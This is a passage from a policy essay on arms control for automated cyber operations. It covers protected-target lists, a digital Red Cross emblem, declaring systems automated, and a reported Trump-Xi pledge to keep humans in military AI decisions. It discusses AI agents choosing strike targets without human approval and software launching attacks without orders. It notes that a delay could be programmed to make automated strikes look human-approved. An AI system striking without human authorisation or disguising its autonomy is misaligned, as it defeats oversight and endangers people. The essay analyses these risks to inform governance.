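Declaring some targets off limits has much more support, at least on paper. UN members have endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in 2014 that the United States, Russia and China agree not to intrude into each other's nuclear command systems. In June 2021 President Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he said should be off limits. The list included energy, banking, food and government buildings, so it covered most of what hackers attack.

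In a narrower but longer-lasting agreement, signed in 1988, India and Pakistan promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of where those facilities are every 1 January since 1992, including in 2020, less than a year after each had sent aircraft to bomb the other's territory.

Software could follow a list of off-limits targets better than people do, because it never gets angry and can check every address before acting. But the list would be hard to write. A reactor is easy to find on a map, but the addresses of a nuclear command network are among the last things a state would give an adversary. Scrambling the addresses wouldn't help much, because the older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values. The adversary could scramble them all the same way and match the results in seconds. Some satellites and radio links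 also carry both nuclear and ordinary military messages. A state that declared all of them off limits would protect much of its conventional force too, and its rival would object.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a digital version of its emblem that software could use to recognize the computers of hospitals and aid agencies as protected. Researchers at ETH Zurich designed one that relies on digital signatures and lets attackers check for the emblem without revealing themselves. Attackers would probably not check if doing so exposed them. Programs built to respect the emblem would avoid marked computers, but criminal gangs could use it to find hospitals. Armed forces might also put it on their own servers, as a few have misused the physical emblem. Outside auditors could catch some of this misuse by controlling who gets a signature.

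Verification is weakest where a violation would be most dangerous. If malware turned up in a nuclear command network, the owner would know that somebody had broken the agreement but would still have to work out who. Such a network would also be an attractive place for an intruder to plant another country's tools and shift the blame.

### Saying that a system is automated

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested in 2021 that states could mark uncrewed ships and aircraft to show their level of autonomy. The cyber equivalent would be a statement such as "our network blocks foreign addresses automatically, and a block is not a decision by our government". This could keep officials from mistaking a routine block for the first step of an attack. Such a statement is easy to make and would be useful for any system that blocks on a large scale.

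Outsiders cannot check a state's claim that its software launched a strike without orders, and a government could order a strike and then blame the software. The legal rule that a state is responsible for its software anyway may not calm anyone. Announcing automatic retaliation can look like a threat, as some teams in the nuclear war game intended. States should probably announce automatic blocking, which reassures people, and avoid automatic counterstrikes altogether, because announcing those would show someone who forges the source of an attack what he could trigger. Support for this approach in cyber defence seems to be confined to a few academics.

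### A pledge to keep people in the decision

Heads of government have come closest to agreeing on this proposal. In November 2024 Biden and Xi said that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting two years later, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had gone further and agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

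Only the American side has described the agreement this way. No written statement after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) set Bessent's version beside a report from China's official news agency, which quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no limits on military systems, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raised the question of whether a commander has to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. China does seem willing to discuss rules. In late November its foreign minister and his Dutch counterpart issued a joint statement supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to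 El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

Taken literally, Bessent's wording would barely apply to automated cyber response. Disabling one foreign server is not a major military operation. An army that launched a tool like ECHOTRIBBLE would also comply, because a person would choose the mission, even if the agent chose every target. A pledge that covered automated response would require a person to approve each action that disrupts a computer in another country.

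TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In cyber operations, the victim's only evidence would be how quickly the reply came. If a server goes down two seconds after an intrusion, no person considered that particular strike. A reply after an hour doesn't show that a person was involved, because software can be programmed to wait. But waiting an hour to look human would remove the speed that made the system dangerous, and it would give leaders time to telephone each other.

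Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents, and American officers say much the same about their own plans. Each side therefore has a motive to cheat. The pledge is still plausible because retaliation can wait, so a side that keeps it loses little. Negotiators would be under pressure to write an exception for attacks still in progress. An automated system would classify most attacks that way, so the exception could easily make the pledge meaningless.
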